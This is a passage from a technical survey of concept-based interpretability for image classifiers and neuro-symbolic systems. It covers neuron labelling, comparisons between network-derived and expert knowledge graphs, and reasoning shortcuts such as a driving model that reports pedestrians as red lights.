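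Six of the 32 neurons had the label "snowy mountain", one of the ten scenes the network was trained to recognize. Such a label may be correct, but it gives no reason for the classification. Another label was "broccoli, cheese", which is surprising because none of the scenes has much to do with either. The neuron responded to 95 per cent of the held-back pictures of broccoli and cheese and to 40 per cent of the others. Perhaps it responds to food on tables, or to something about close-up pictures of food.

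When the group retrained the network for a later experiment, they could confirm only 25 labels, 24 of which passed the test. The names therefore apply only to one trained network, and anyone who retrains it has to look for names again.

That later experiment, reported in *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026), shows that a correct name can leave out part of what activates a neuron. The researchers used image generators to make artificial counterparts of 793 photographs. They made some from a text description of the scene and its objects, and others from both a description and the original photograph, which kept the layout similar. If a neuron responded only to the object in its label, the real and artificial images should have activated it about equally.

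Where a neuron's label matched an object in the photograph, the real image produced the higher activation in 66 per cent of comparisons with images generated from text and 74 per cent of comparisons with images generated from photographs. The generators may have left out some objects or drawn them badly, but the higher percentage is for the photograph-based images, which stayed closer to the originals. There was already a hint of this difference between real and generated images in the 2023 experiment, where most of the crosswalk pictures shown as failing to activate neuron 1 were computer-generated.

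Sen Sarma and colleagues report a much larger effect for neurons that had responded especially strongly to the real photograph. The real image produced the stronger response in 92 to 96 per cent of these cases. That figure is less informative because, after selecting a neuron's strongest responses, we should expect weaker ones to almost any second image, real or artificial.

### Neurons that respond to several things

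Researchers who extended Network Dissection to combinations of labels found that some neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The scene classifier may have such neurons too. ECII returns a ranked list of descriptions for each neuron. The third description for neuron 1 was "bushes, bush", and the neuron responded to 48 per cent of the pictures of bushes. Neuron 7 failed the test for its first label, "toothbrush, pipage", but responded to 95 per cent of the pictures for its second, "clamp lamp". Repeating the whole procedure with every neuron's second description confirmed 14 labels, all of which passed the statistical test.

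Some second labels suggest that a neuron has one broader meaning rather than two separate ones. Neuron 3 was first labeled "night table" and then "pillow", so "bedroom" might cover both. There was a vaguer case in the pilot experiment, where the first 50 descriptions of one neuron included "floor", "ceiling", "window", "chair" and "lamp", which together describe almost any room.

If a neuron responds to many things, its activation is weak evidence for the object in its label. The 2024 error-margin paper measures this by counting how often pictures without the object activate the neuron. The neuron for "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a highway, responded to 96 per cent of the pictures of central reservations and 85 per cent of the others. Its label had still passed the statistical test, with a p-value below 0.00001, because the activations for central reservations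 were higher on average.

Raising the activation threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Only 20 per cent of the other pictures brought this neuron above 40 per cent of its highest activation. For the crosswalk neuron, that threshold is 4.36, but the median activation for held-back crosswalk pictures was 4.13, so more than half of them would be missed.

Another remedy is to require several neurons to respond together. Dalal and colleagues point out that networks plausibly spread information over groups of neurons.

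| Label | Neurons that must respond | Pictures with the object | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 0 | 89% | 72% |
| Building | 0 and 63 | 80% | 43% |
| Skyscraper | 22 | 99% | 55% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 54 and 63 | 95% | 29% |
| Skyscraper | 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 81% | 13% |

The groups are much better than single neurons, but they miss more objects. 64 neurons can form about $2^{64}$ groups, far too many to test, so the researchers tested only groups of neurons with related labels. This search would miss a group of neurons with unrelated labels. Methods that link many features to a graph at once are one way to avoid this problem.

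Dalal and colleagues explain error margins incorrectly. About 12.4 per cent of pictures without a buffet activate the "buffet" neuron above 20 per cent of its maximum. From this, they conclude that when the neuron responds this strongly, the picture lacks a buffet in at most about 12.4 per cent of cases. But that share also depends on how common buffets are. Among 1,000 photographs, 10 of which show a buffet, the neuron would respond this strongly to about 123 of the 990 without one. Even if it also responded to all 10 with a buffet, about 92 per cent of its detections would be wrong.

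The margins can also be too low for other photographs. The researchers added missing annotations to 1,050 images from ADE20K and measured the false alarm rate again. It fell for many labels but rose from 12.4 to 25.8 per cent for "buffet".

### A vocabulary of edges and textures

Concept induction can only return names that its ontology contains. If the ontology contains only objects, every neuron will be named after objects, even one that responds to vertical lines. Hitzler's group recognized this limit in 2023 and suggested adding colours, contrasts and the positions of lines and round shapes.

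In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) used such a vocabulary to study whether crop classifiers rely on the background. An earlier study had trained networks on whole photographs and tested them on 20-by-20-pixel patches from the four corners and the centre. Most patches showed little or none of the plant. If a network still classified them better than chance, it had probably learned from the background.

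The new study used five of those datasets, two with photographs of weeds and one each with photographs of cassava diseases, sugarcane diseases and flowers. It examined a middle, a fairly deep and a deep layer in each of four network architectures. In each layer, the researchers selected up to 50 neurons whose activations varied a lot and correlated with the network's confidence in its prediction.

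They described each patch with standard measurements of edges, textures and brightness, and divided the range of each measurement into intervals. In the resulting knowledge graph, a patch might have one texture measurement between 0.105 and 0.150. These graphs were far smaller than the Wikipedia hierarchy, so the researchers could use DL-Learner, with a limit of 60 seconds per search. They searched separately for each neuron and each family of measurements, which gave 105,000 neuron-feature pairs.

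Each search used 70 per cent of the patches, and the other 30 per cent served as a test. A pair counted as validated if patches that fitted the description activated the neuron significantly more than the rest, and if the difference was large enough. To measure its size, the researchers used Cliff's delta,

$$\delta = P(a^+ > a^-) - P(a^+ < a^-),$$

where $a^+$ is the neuron's activation for a random patch that fits the description and $a^-$ its activation for one that doesn't. They required at least 0.33, which means, if there are no ties, that the patch that fits wins about two times out of three.

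Of the 105,000 pairs, 48,013 produced a description that the researchers could test, and 13,164 of these (27.4 per cent) were validated. The rate was much higher in the middle layers than in the deep ones:

| Measurements | Middle | Fairly deep | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (average over datasets and patch positions) | 40.2% | 26.9% | 12.0% |
| Edge statistics | 64.5% | not tested | not tested |
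| Gabor filters (stripes of a given width and direction) | 60.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Tamura texture (coarseness, contrast, direction) | 55.2% | 46.6% | 33.6% |
| Chebyshev–Fourier (fine and coarse patterns) | 54.4% | 33.8% | 18.0% |

The overall rates exaggerate the decline. The researchers had asked the language model Claude Sonnet which measurements suited which layers, and so tested the two most successful families only in the middle layers. But the rates also fell for Tamura texture and the Chebyshev–Fourier measurements, which they tested at all three depths, so at least part of the decline is real.

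Deep neurons are not necessarily harder to name. In the scene experiment, 19 of the 50 active neurons in the last hidden layer had object names that passed the test. Deep neurons probably respond more to objects and less to simple textures, but the crop study had no names for objects. Conversely, the Wikipedia hierarchy might produce few valid labels for a middle layer, even if its neurons respond very consistently to edges.

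The texture vocabulary also makes comparison with experts harder. A plant pathologist can judge whether brown spots are a good reason to diagnose a disease, but can't judge a texture measurement between 0.105 and 0.150 until someone works out what patches with values in that range look like.

### Reliance on the background

One might expect a network that relies heavily on the background to have more neurons with a valid description of background patches. Counting such neurons would then be a convenient way to detect the problem. Dalal and colleagues found no such relationship:

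| Dataset | Patch accuracy above chance (percentage points) | Pairs validated |
|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 | 29.0% |
| OpenSprayer (weeds) | 20.2 | 22.0% |
| Cassava | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Oxford flowers | 0.7 | 28.0% |

The flower networks could hardly classify the patches, yet they had almost the same share of validated pairs as the WeedCrop networks, which relied on the background most. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.1. Five datasets are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but they show that the count is an unreliable warning sign.

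The order of the datasets also depends on the criterion for validation. If statistical significance alone were enough, 54 per cent of the pairs for cassava would pass, moving it from last place to second, just behind sugarcane at 55 per cent. Cassava has by far the most photographs, so even small differences are easily significant. WeedCrop would fall to last place with 29 per cent. More reliance on the background would still not be associated with more nameable neurons.

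The measure of background reliance also has a weakness, because it takes chance accuracy to be one divided by the number of classes, even when the classes differ in size. If 60 per cent of the photographs in a five-class dataset show the same disease, a network that always predicts that disease is right 60 per cent of the time and seems to beat chance by 40 percentage points, without using the background. The earlier study found that unequal class sizes explained some, but not all, of the accuracy on patches.

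The negative result matters because, as with the mapping networks, a network does not always use the information it contains. The flower networks may have neurons that respond reliably to the background while the later layers ignore them. A network can also depend on the background through a handful of neurons, which would barely change a count of thousands of pairs. A supervisor who finds many neurons whose names refer to the background therefore still needs a test such as the patches to check whether the network uses that information.

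### From a name to a reason

The scene experiments also stop at the names, but there the next step would be fairly easy. The 64 neurons are in the last layer before the output, so the score for scene $c$ is a weighted sum of their activations,

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{k,c}\,a_k,$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of neuron $k$, $w_{k,c}$ its weight for the scene and $b_c$ a constant. If the crosswalk neuron had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 for "street", it would add 2 to that score. With a weight near zero, its name would be irrelevant to the decision. A researcher could draw a link from "crosswalk" to every scene for which the neuron has a positive weight and compare the links with an expert graph, as Bennetot and colleagues did with the weights of their façade classifier.

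The comparison would be only as reliable as the neurons' names. The crosswalk neuron also responds to more than a quarter of the pictures found with other labels, so the link from "crosswalk" to "street" could match the expert graph even if the neuron was responding to parked cars. In the façade classifier, human annotations at least defined what the detector was supposed to find. Here the name is a guess made after training, and it remains a guess even if an expert approves it.

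A weighted sum is not enough for the middle layers of the crop networks, because many layers lie between the neuron and the output. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their associations don't establish which features influence a classification, and suggest altering or removing a feature in the image to see whether the prediction changes. Researchers could also change the activations directly, as de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did with the train classifiers. For example, they could set a "soil texture" neuron to its usual value for other backgrounds and check whether the diagnosis of a cassava leaf changes.

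## Comparing a graph extracted from a network with a graph made by people

Researchers can combine what they read from a network into a graph and compare it with a graph made by people, instead of naming hidden neurons one by one. The extracted graph describes a whole layer or network, whereas X-NeSyL's SHAP attribution graph describes a single prediction. If the extracted graph links wolves to forests and the human graph does not, the network may be relying on the background. But that conclusion holds only if "forest" is the right name for the node and the link reflects something the network has learned.

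### BAGEL: a graph of classes and concepts

Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, present BAGEL, a tool that draws such graphs for image classifiers. The nodes are classes, such as "wolf", and concepts, such as "forest". BAGEL compares the network with the images in a dataset, not with an expert graph. For the dataset, the strength of the link between class $y$ and concept $c$ is the share of the class's images that show the concept:

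$$p_{\text{data}}(c \mid y) = \frac{N_{y,c}}{N_y}.$$

For the network, Chorna and colleagues train a probe for each concept and layer, a logistic regression $g$ that receives the layer's activations $\phi_\ell(x)$ for image $x$. The strength of the link is the probe's average output over the images of the class:

$$p_{\text{net}}^{(\ell)}(c \mid y) = \frac{1}{N_y}\sum_{x \in y} g\bigl(\phi_\ell(x)\bigr).$$

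BAGEL then applies a threshold, normally 0.5, to both numbers and colours the link:

| Colour | Dataset | Network | Chorna and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above | above | the network shares the dataset's bias |
| Blue | above | below | the network has not learned the dataset's bias |
| Red | below | above | the network has a bias of its own |

They fine-tuned eight networks, from the small AlexNet to the 101-layer ResNeXt101, on five datasets: huskies and wolves, kit foxes and red foxes, cats and dogs, skin lesions, and the MonuMAI façades. People had labelled the concepts in the façade and skin photographs. CLIP labelled them in the other three datasets, so people made neither side of the comparison there.

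In the graph for one layer of a fox classifier, most links were green. "Grassland" and "white underside" had blue links, and "brown" and "forest" had red ones. A classifier for huskies and wolves had red links to "forest", "mountain" and "wood". Chorna and colleagues suggest that this classifier may associate these backgrounds with one of the animals.

The red links may also come from the probes. Chorna and colleagues gave rare concepts extra weight in training, which raises the probes' outputs for those concepts. Suppose that a dataset has equal numbers of wolf and husky photographs, and that 25 per cent of the wolf photographs and 15 per cent of the husky photographs show a forest. Suppose also that a layer distinguishes the two animals but contains no other information about forests. An ordinary logistic regression would output 0.25 for every wolf. With balanced weights, each photograph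 with a forest counts four times as much as one without, so the odds rise from 1:3 to 4:3 and the output becomes 0.57. BAGEL would then draw a red link from "wolf" to "forest", although the layer doesn't represent forests. Repeating the analysis without the extra weight would show which red links remain.

### What the recall scores measure

Chorna and colleagues tested BAGEL by checking whether it found the five concepts most biased towards one class in each dataset. They compared the network with the dataset in two ways. The F1 version compares the links after applying the threshold, and the JS version measures the distance between the probabilities. They also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept, and a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a longer list of features with only a few active at once. The table gives the share of the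 five concepts each method found at its best layer, averaged over the eight networks.

| Dataset | BAGEL, F1 | BAGEL, JS | TCAV | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Kit and red foxes | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Skin lesions | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Façades | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.68 |

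Neither version of BAGEL is best throughout. The F1 version scored exactly 0.80 for all eight networks on cats and dogs, skin lesions and façades, and 0.60 for all eight on foxes. Even networks as different as AlexNet and ResNeXt101 got the same scores, so the score seems to depend mainly on the dataset. This is unsurprising, because the probes learn from the same concept labels that determine the right answer. Like the mapping networks for trains, the probes can find a concept that the network never uses, as Chorna and colleagues acknowledge. They add that the explanation with the highest recall is not necessarily the best.

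The cat and dog dataset would have allowed a better test, because its cats are black and its dogs are white. But its published list of concepts includes whiskers, snouts and floppy ears but no colours. If the list is complete, BAGEL could not have found the colour bias, the only bias known to be in the dataset. The list may be incomplete, since the lists for foxes and wolves also lack "forest".

### Why structure alone does not fix the names

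BAGEL's concept nodes have names from the start because labelled images define them. Other methods extract nodes without names and match them to a human graph afterwards. A graph with four nodes is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that art historians link Gothic to pointed arches and the Hispanic-Muslim style to horseshoe arches, and that a network's graph links node 1 to node 3 and node 2 to node 4:

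| Human graph | Network's graph |
|---|---|
| Gothic → pointed arch | 1 → 3 |
| Hispanic-Muslim → horseshoe arch | 2 → 4 |

The two graphs have the same shape, but node 1 could be either style. Swapping the styles together with their arches fits just as well. (The same kind of symmetry can make a neuro-symbolic system learn the wrong concepts.)

Outside information can rule out the swap. Nodes 1 and 2 may be the network's outputs, which have names because people labelled the training photographs. If node 1 is Gothic, node 3 is matched to the pointed arch. But node 3 might respond to grey stone and node 4 to palm trees. The graphs would still match perfectly, and grey stone, an unreliable clue, would be labelled as a pointed arch, which is a good reason to call a building Gothic. To find the mistake, someone has to check which photographs activate node 3.

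### Wider Vision: matching through shared class names

In *Wider Vision*, Liu, Delany and McKeever (2021) tried to name the features of VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Their human graph came from ConceptNet, a large collection of everyday statements such as "a leopard is a cat". For the network's graph, they took the 25,088 features in one layer and linked each class to those whose activations correlated most strongly with it.

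The 1,000 class names appear in both graphs and serve as anchors. Liu and colleagues used entity alignment, a technique for finding nodes in two graphs that stand for the same thing. Their program gives every node a position in a shared space and moves the two nodes of each anchor pair closer together. They trained it on 900 pairs and tested it on the other 100. A test succeeded if the node closest to a network class was the ConceptNet node with the same name. With a tenth of the edges, 43 per cent of the tests succeeded, far more than expected by chance. Accuracy fell below 10 per cent when they included more than 40 per cent of the edges, although it was more stable when they gave matching classes the same number of edges.

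The 43 per cent figure measures how well the program matches classes, whose names people already know, not how well it names hidden features. Liu and colleagues also made the graphs more similar before matching them, by linking two classes in the network's graph whenever ConceptNet links them. Running the program with only these copied links would show how much the network's features contribute to the result.

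The evidence for the features is mainly examples. Some features near "screen" and "television" responded to screens. Results were better with "is a" statements than "has a" statements, which is unfortunate because "a cat has a tail" is closer to a reason for a classification than "a cat is an animal". Liu and colleagues add that ConceptNet contains many statements that no photograph can show, and that the same feature may respond to a monitor in one image and a window frame in another.

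### Turning matches into supervision

Li and Zhou (2024), in *Aligning Knowledge Graphs Provided by Humans and Generated from Neural Networks in Specific Tasks*, use the matches to train the network. Their network turns each image into a table of numbers between 0 and 1, one for every possible triple of unnamed entities and relations. The network's graph for that image contains every triple with a value of at least 0.5. Other parts of the network use this table to perform the task.

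The matching works as follows:

1. Every symbol, human or unnamed, receives a long vector of values close to +1 or −1.
2. A triple $(A, B, C)$ becomes the vector $K = H * A + R * B + T * C$, where $*$ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and $H$, $R$ and $T$ mark the head, relation and tail.
3. A matching algorithm pairs the network's triples with the most similar human triples.
4. Training reduces the average of $1 - \cos(K_{\text{net}}, K_{\text{human}})$ over the pairs by changing the vectors of the unnamed symbols.
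5. Where the network's graph directly contradicts the matched human triples, they serve as labels for correcting it.

Li and Zhou tested this on handwritten digits. Their human graph had 13 entities (the ten digits, "straight", "cross" and "curve") and 15 triples, such as one recording that a digit contains a curve. The network had 28 unnamed entities. After ten passes through the data, every human concept had a match, with an average cosine similarity of 0.993. The network classified 97.2 per cent of the test digits correctly, while ordinary convolutional networks exceed 99 per cent. Li and Zhou did not train the same network without the human graph, so the effect of the supervision is unknown.

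The similarity of 0.993 is weak evidence that the names are right, because training directly increases it. If the vectors start out random, all pairs of triples are about equally dissimilar, and chance largely decides the first matches. Training then makes each unnamed vector resemble its match in the human-made graph, whatever the entity responds to in the images.

The structure of this human graph also cannot identify all the digits. Three shapes allow only eight combinations, including no shapes, so if every triple links a digit to a shape, at least two of the ten digits have identical links. The markers $H$ and $T$ separate digits from shapes but cannot distinguish those two digits from each other. The human triples are also the same for every image, so without labels that connect them to individual images, the network could satisfy them by producing the same table for every drawing.

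In further tests, the similarity rose when the human graph had more entities, relations and triples. It rose most when the network had more unnamed concepts to choose from. Having more concepts makes a match easier to find, but the match is not necessarily correct.

### Graphs from language models

Language models can supply descriptions for unnamed nodes. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) built graphs from features inside a language model as it read a biology textbook. They kept features that were more typical of this book than of history and geology textbooks, and whose descriptions fitted the passages that activated them. One graph links features that occur together. The other links features in layer 20 to features in layer 21 through a transcoder, a simplified model of the computation between the layers. The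 links in this second graph are closer to reasons than BAGEL's, because they describe how one feature contributes to another.

The features formed groups that resembled the book's chapters. But Winnicki and colleagues had also used chapter information to choose the features, which produced part of this agreement. A table of contents is also a much looser standard than an expert graph, because it shows which topics belong together, while an expert graph states how they are related, which a biologist could dispute.

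### Who is wrong when the graphs differ

Low agreement, or a single missing or extra link, may be due to the network, the extraction method or a gap in the experts' graph. Repeating the extraction with different settings helps expose the method's errors. *GPTKB Studio* (2026), which builds graphs by repeatedly questioning a language model, cites earlier experiments by Giordano and Razniewski in which such graphs changed little with the random seed but a lot with the language of the questions. The model is the same in both languages, so a link that appears only in the English graph depends partly on how the questions were asked.

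Another check, also used for probes, is to apply the method to a network that has learned nothing. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) extracted features from a network trained on protein sequences and compared them with the biological concepts in Swiss-Prot, an expert-curated database. In one layer, 2,548 features matched a concept. When they shuffled the network's weights, the only features that matched were those for individual amino acids. The other matches therefore depend on what the network learned.

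Simon and Zou also found gaps in Swiss-Prot. One feature responded to a short pattern called a Nudix box, and all but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the corresponding Swiss-Prot label. They found that InterPro, another database, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein, so the activation was not a false alarm. A third source can thus settle a disagreement between the two graphs. Simon and Zou do not report a correction to Swiss-Prot.

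Sometimes a network's graph and a human graph disagree but both are reasonable. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang and colleagues, 2024) compares an image classifier's confusions with a human hierarchy of its 100 classes. It measures how much of the classifier's uncertainty disappears when its probabilities are added up within each category. For photographs of people, 74 per cent disappeared at the level of "people", so the classifier mostly confused men, women and children with one another. For one photograph, however, it split its probability between shark, whale and dolphin. The hierarchy puts sharks with fish and the other two with aquatic mammals, but they look alike in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the classifier's users need classes grouped by zoology or by appearance. The hierarchy's category "vehicles 2" is harder to defend, because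 it exists to keep every category at exactly five classes.

Graphs made by people can also differ from each other. Chorna and colleagues group the façade elements by style, and they place four of them under styles that the art historians' graph does not link them to. For example, they put the trefoil arch under Islamic architecture instead of Gothic. They do not explain the grouping, so it is unclear whether it reflects the photographs or is a mistake. A graph extracted from a network could not match both sources on these four elements.

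### When experts corrected their graph

No published comparison with a neural network's graph seems to have led experts to correct their own. Boggust and colleagues came fairly close when they showed four specialists in medical coding how hospital records used ICD-9, an international classification of diseases. The specialists noticed that vague codes for "other" and "unspecified" conditions were too common. But the comparison used codes that people had assigned, not a network's output, and the World Health Organization had already made the codes more specific in the next edition.

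A clear case of correction comes from biology, where the graph was extracted from experimental data. Dutkowski, Kramer and colleagues (2013), in *A gene ontology inferred from molecular networks*, grouped yeast genes into a hierarchy of 4,123 terms, based on how the genes and their proteins interact. They compared it with the Gene Ontology, a hierarchy of gene functions maintained by experts. Their program matched terms by their position and by the genes they shared. If one term covers genes a, b and c and another covers b, c and d, they share two of four genes, a similarity of 0.5. The genes have the same names in both hierarchies, so they show what each term covers, which class names could not do for VGG-16's features.

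The extracted hierarchy contained 58 per cent of the cellular components in the Gene Ontology. Dutkowski and colleagues had tuned two of their four data sources using the Gene Ontology, but leaving those two out gave a very similar result. They also found 449 terms and 123 relations that had strong support in the data but were missing from the experts' version.

They submitted those that the scientific literature also supported well, and the Gene Ontology's editor changed the graph. The editor added a common parent for two related protein complexes, INO80 and SWR1, and another for SWI/SNF and RSC. The editor also added three missing relations between existing terms and assigned the products of three genes to a complex called BLOC-1. Biologists had already published the evidence for each change, and the comparison helped the curators find what they had overlooked.

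## Driving decisions: correct answers from wrongly learned concepts

A neuro-symbolic system can have the experts' rules built in, so that all its decisions follow from them. It can still reach the right decisions with wrongly learned concepts, which is called a reasoning shortcut. Similarly, the small graph of styles and arches in the previous section could match with its names swapped.

The standard example comes from BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images from 2020. The images are labeled with the actions the driver may take, such as stopping or moving forward, and with which of 21 yes/no concepts explain those actions. Researchers can train a system on the action labels alone, then use the concept labels to check what it learned.

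### A pedestrian reported as a red light

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) describe a simplified version of the task in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. A car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A neural network, the concept extractor, predicts whether each of these two concepts is present in the image, and fixed rules turn its predictions into a decision. Training adjusts the extractor until the decisions match the "stop" and "go" labels. The labels do not specify which images show pedestrians.

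Suppose the extractor learns to report a red light for both red lights and pedestrians, and never reports a pedestrian:

| Image shows | Intended concepts | Reported concepts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | red light | red light | stop |
| Pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Both | red light, pedestrian | red light | stop |
| Neither | none | none | go |

The decision is right in every row, so training does not correct the extractor. More images would not help, because these four rows already cover every combination.

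In a hypothetical test of 100 images, 20 show only a red light, 10 only a pedestrian, 5 both and 65 neither. The network makes all 100 decisions correctly but misses all 15 pedestrians. Its accuracy is still 90 per cent for red lights and 85 per cent for pedestrians, because most images show neither. Researchers therefore often use the F1 score, which is high only if the network detects most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. Here it is 0.83 for red lights and 0 for pedestrians.

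The confusion becomes dangerous when someone reuses the extractor with different rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine an autonomous ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a 2025 overview (revised August 2026) by the same four researchers and five others, adds the condition that no pedestrian is on the street. When a pedestrian is ahead, the extractor outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on.

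The original car's explanations are also wrong. When it stops for a pedestrian, it gives a red light as the reason. This would pass a check against an expert graph, since a red light is a good reason to stop. The explanation is also faithful to the last step, because the rules did derive the decision from the symbol "red light". Only a comparison with the image reveals the error. Formal verification could prove that the car stops whenever the symbol "pedestrian" is present, but it would not catch the error because this extractor never produces that symbol.

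### Counting the possible meanings

Let $c$ be the true concepts in an image and $\beta$ the fixed rules that turn concepts into a label. Let $\alpha(c)$ be the concepts that the extractor reports when the true ones are $c$. This remapping preserves every label if

$$\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta(c)$$

for every combination $c$ in the training data. The intended remapping is $\alpha(c) = c$, and any other solution is a reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues proved that one can count the shortcuts by going through all possible remappings and checking this condition. Their count assumes that the image determines the concepts, that the concepts determine the label, and that the extractor reports the same concepts for all images with the same true ones.

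For the stop rule, the first digit stands for a red light and the second for a pedestrian, so 10 means a red light and no pedestrian.

| True concepts | Label | Reports that give this label | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | go | 00 | 1 |
| 10 | stop | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |
| 01 | stop | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |
| 11 | stop | 10, 01, 11 | 3 |

If the extractor can learn any remapping, the four choices are independent, and 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 remappings preserve every label. One keeps the intended meanings, and the other 26 are shortcuts. In general, a label that fits $M$ combinations multiplies the count by $M^M$. If "go" also requires a green light, one of the eight combinations of three concepts means "go" and seven mean "stop", so the count rises to $7^7$, or 823,543.

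The number drops sharply if each concept can depend only on its own part of the image. Suppose one network receives only the traffic light and another only the crossing. The remapping then has the form $\alpha(r,p) = (a(r), b(p))$, where $r$ is the red light and $p$ the pedestrian. Each of the functions $a$ and $b$ can keep the true value, reverse it, always give 0 or always give 1, so there are 16 remappings. The training labels exclude all but one of them:

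1. An image with neither concept must lead to "go", so $a(0) = 0$ and $b(0) = 0$.
2. An image with only a red light must lead to "stop". Since $b(0) = 0$, it follows that $a(1) = 1$.
3. An image with only a pedestrian must also lead to "stop", so $b(1) = 1$.

Both networks therefore keep the true value, and only the intended meaning remains possible. But step 3 requires an image of a pedestrian without a red light. If every pedestrian in the training data appears with a red light, a network that always outputs "no pedestrian" also fits the labels.

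Under some rules, a system can learn the wrong concepts even when it processes each input separately. For example, a lamp with two switches might be on when exactly one switch is up. A system that reads both switches upside down always predicts correctly whether the lamp is on, even if a separate network reads each switch. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* counts, in general, 16 ways to remap the switch positions that keep the prediction correct, and two when the same function reads each switch separately.

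According to the overview, if the intended remapping is the only one left, the common systems based on probabilistic logic are guaranteed to have learned the right concepts when they have unlimited data and predict the labels perfectly. This holds at least for combinations that occur in training.

### Finding out whether it has happened

A network that follows every expert rule may still have learned concepts that differ from the experts'. The existence of such shortcuts does not prove that a given network has learned one. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues found that shortcuts arose in experiments even with large and unbiased datasets. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presented rsbench, a collection of test tasks and measuring tools, and concluded that obtaining good concepts was "a far-from-solved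 problem" for both neuro-symbolic and purely neural systems.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured this on rsbench tasks with DeepProbLog, which computes a label's probability by summing the probabilities of all concept combinations that imply it. In MNIST-EvenOdd, it receives two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. It read 8 per cent of the digits correctly, no better than guessing among ten. On BDD-OIA, its average F1 score for the concepts was 0.08. A low concept score is a sign of a shortcut only if the system predicts the labels well. On dashcam images, some errors may come from objects that are small or partly hidden.

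The most direct check compares the reported concepts with human labels on a set of test images. A table of true against reported concepts would show pedestrians reported as red lights. rsbench also measures concept collapse, the share of possible concept combinations that the network never reports. But this measure doesn't detect a complete swap of two concepts. If the extractor reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian, it still uses all the combinations, so its collapse is zero.

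Without concept labels, researchers can train several concept extractors and compare them. If the extractors all predict the task labels well but disagree about a concept, the task labels do not determine that concept's meaning. Agreement is less informative, because all the extractors may have learned the same shortcut.

A tool in rsbench can also check a task for shortcuts before any network is trained. Two yes/no concepts have 256 possible remappings and three have more than 16 million, so checking each one soon becomes impractical. The tool instead turns the condition on $\alpha$ into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions it has. To keep the formula manageable, the tool assumes separate processing, so it can miss shortcuts available to a network that processes the whole image at once.

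Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, ask instead whether any shortcut exists. Their program searches for a second mapping that satisfies the rules. If it finds none, the rules determine what the concepts mean. They prove that deciding whether the rules do this is coNP-complete, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely. When the program finds shortcuts, a second procedure adds constraints until only the intended mapping remains.

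### Causes and remedies

Marconato and colleagues trace reasoning shortcuts to four factors: the rules, the combinations in the training data, the loss, and the remappings the network can learn. Each of the first six remedies below changes at least one of these factors.

| Remedy | Main cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Annotation | Removes all shortcuts if the labels cover every combination |
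| More rules | Experts' time | None in general |
| Several tasks | Labels for every task | Fewer shortcuts, sometimes none |
| Prototypes | A few labelled images per concept | As good as full concept labels if images of a concept form a cluster |
| Separate processing | Locating each object | Fewer shortcuts, sometimes none |
| Reconstruction | An additional network | Excludes merged concepts but not swapped ones |
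| Reported uncertainty | Several networks or a more complex one | Shortcuts remain, but the user can see which concepts they affect |

**Concept labels** let the loss penalize wrong concepts directly, as it did in the knee networks. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network could learn the labelled ones and get the rest wrong. With 21 yes/no concepts there are 2,097,152 combinations, although many will never occur on a road.

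A few well-chosen labels may be enough if the rules determine the remaining concepts. In an example from Takemura and colleagues, a network has four outputs that should stand for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules state only that the first and last add up to 3, and so do the middle two. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy these rules. Fixing the second output as 1 leaves two of them, not four as Takemura and colleagues write, because the third output must then be 2 and only the order of 0 and 3 remains open. One more label, for the first or last output, settles that order.

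*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* suggests adding the rule that a light is never red and green at once. An extractor that mistakes a pedestrian for a red light when the light is actually green would then break this rule, unless it also fails to report the green light. Red light, green light and pedestrian can occur in six combinations on the road. The stop rule alone allows 5,184 remappings of these six, and the extra rule reduces them to 1,024.

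Experts can also write a wrong rule, so Song and Hoehndorf (2026) treat expert axioms as soft in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. A hard axiom gives any combination that violates it a probability of zero, whereas a soft axiom multiplies the combination's weight by $e^{-\beta\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the axiom and $\beta$ is the overall strength of the ontology (above, $\beta$ denoted the rules). If both are 1, the combination keeps 37 per cent of its weight.

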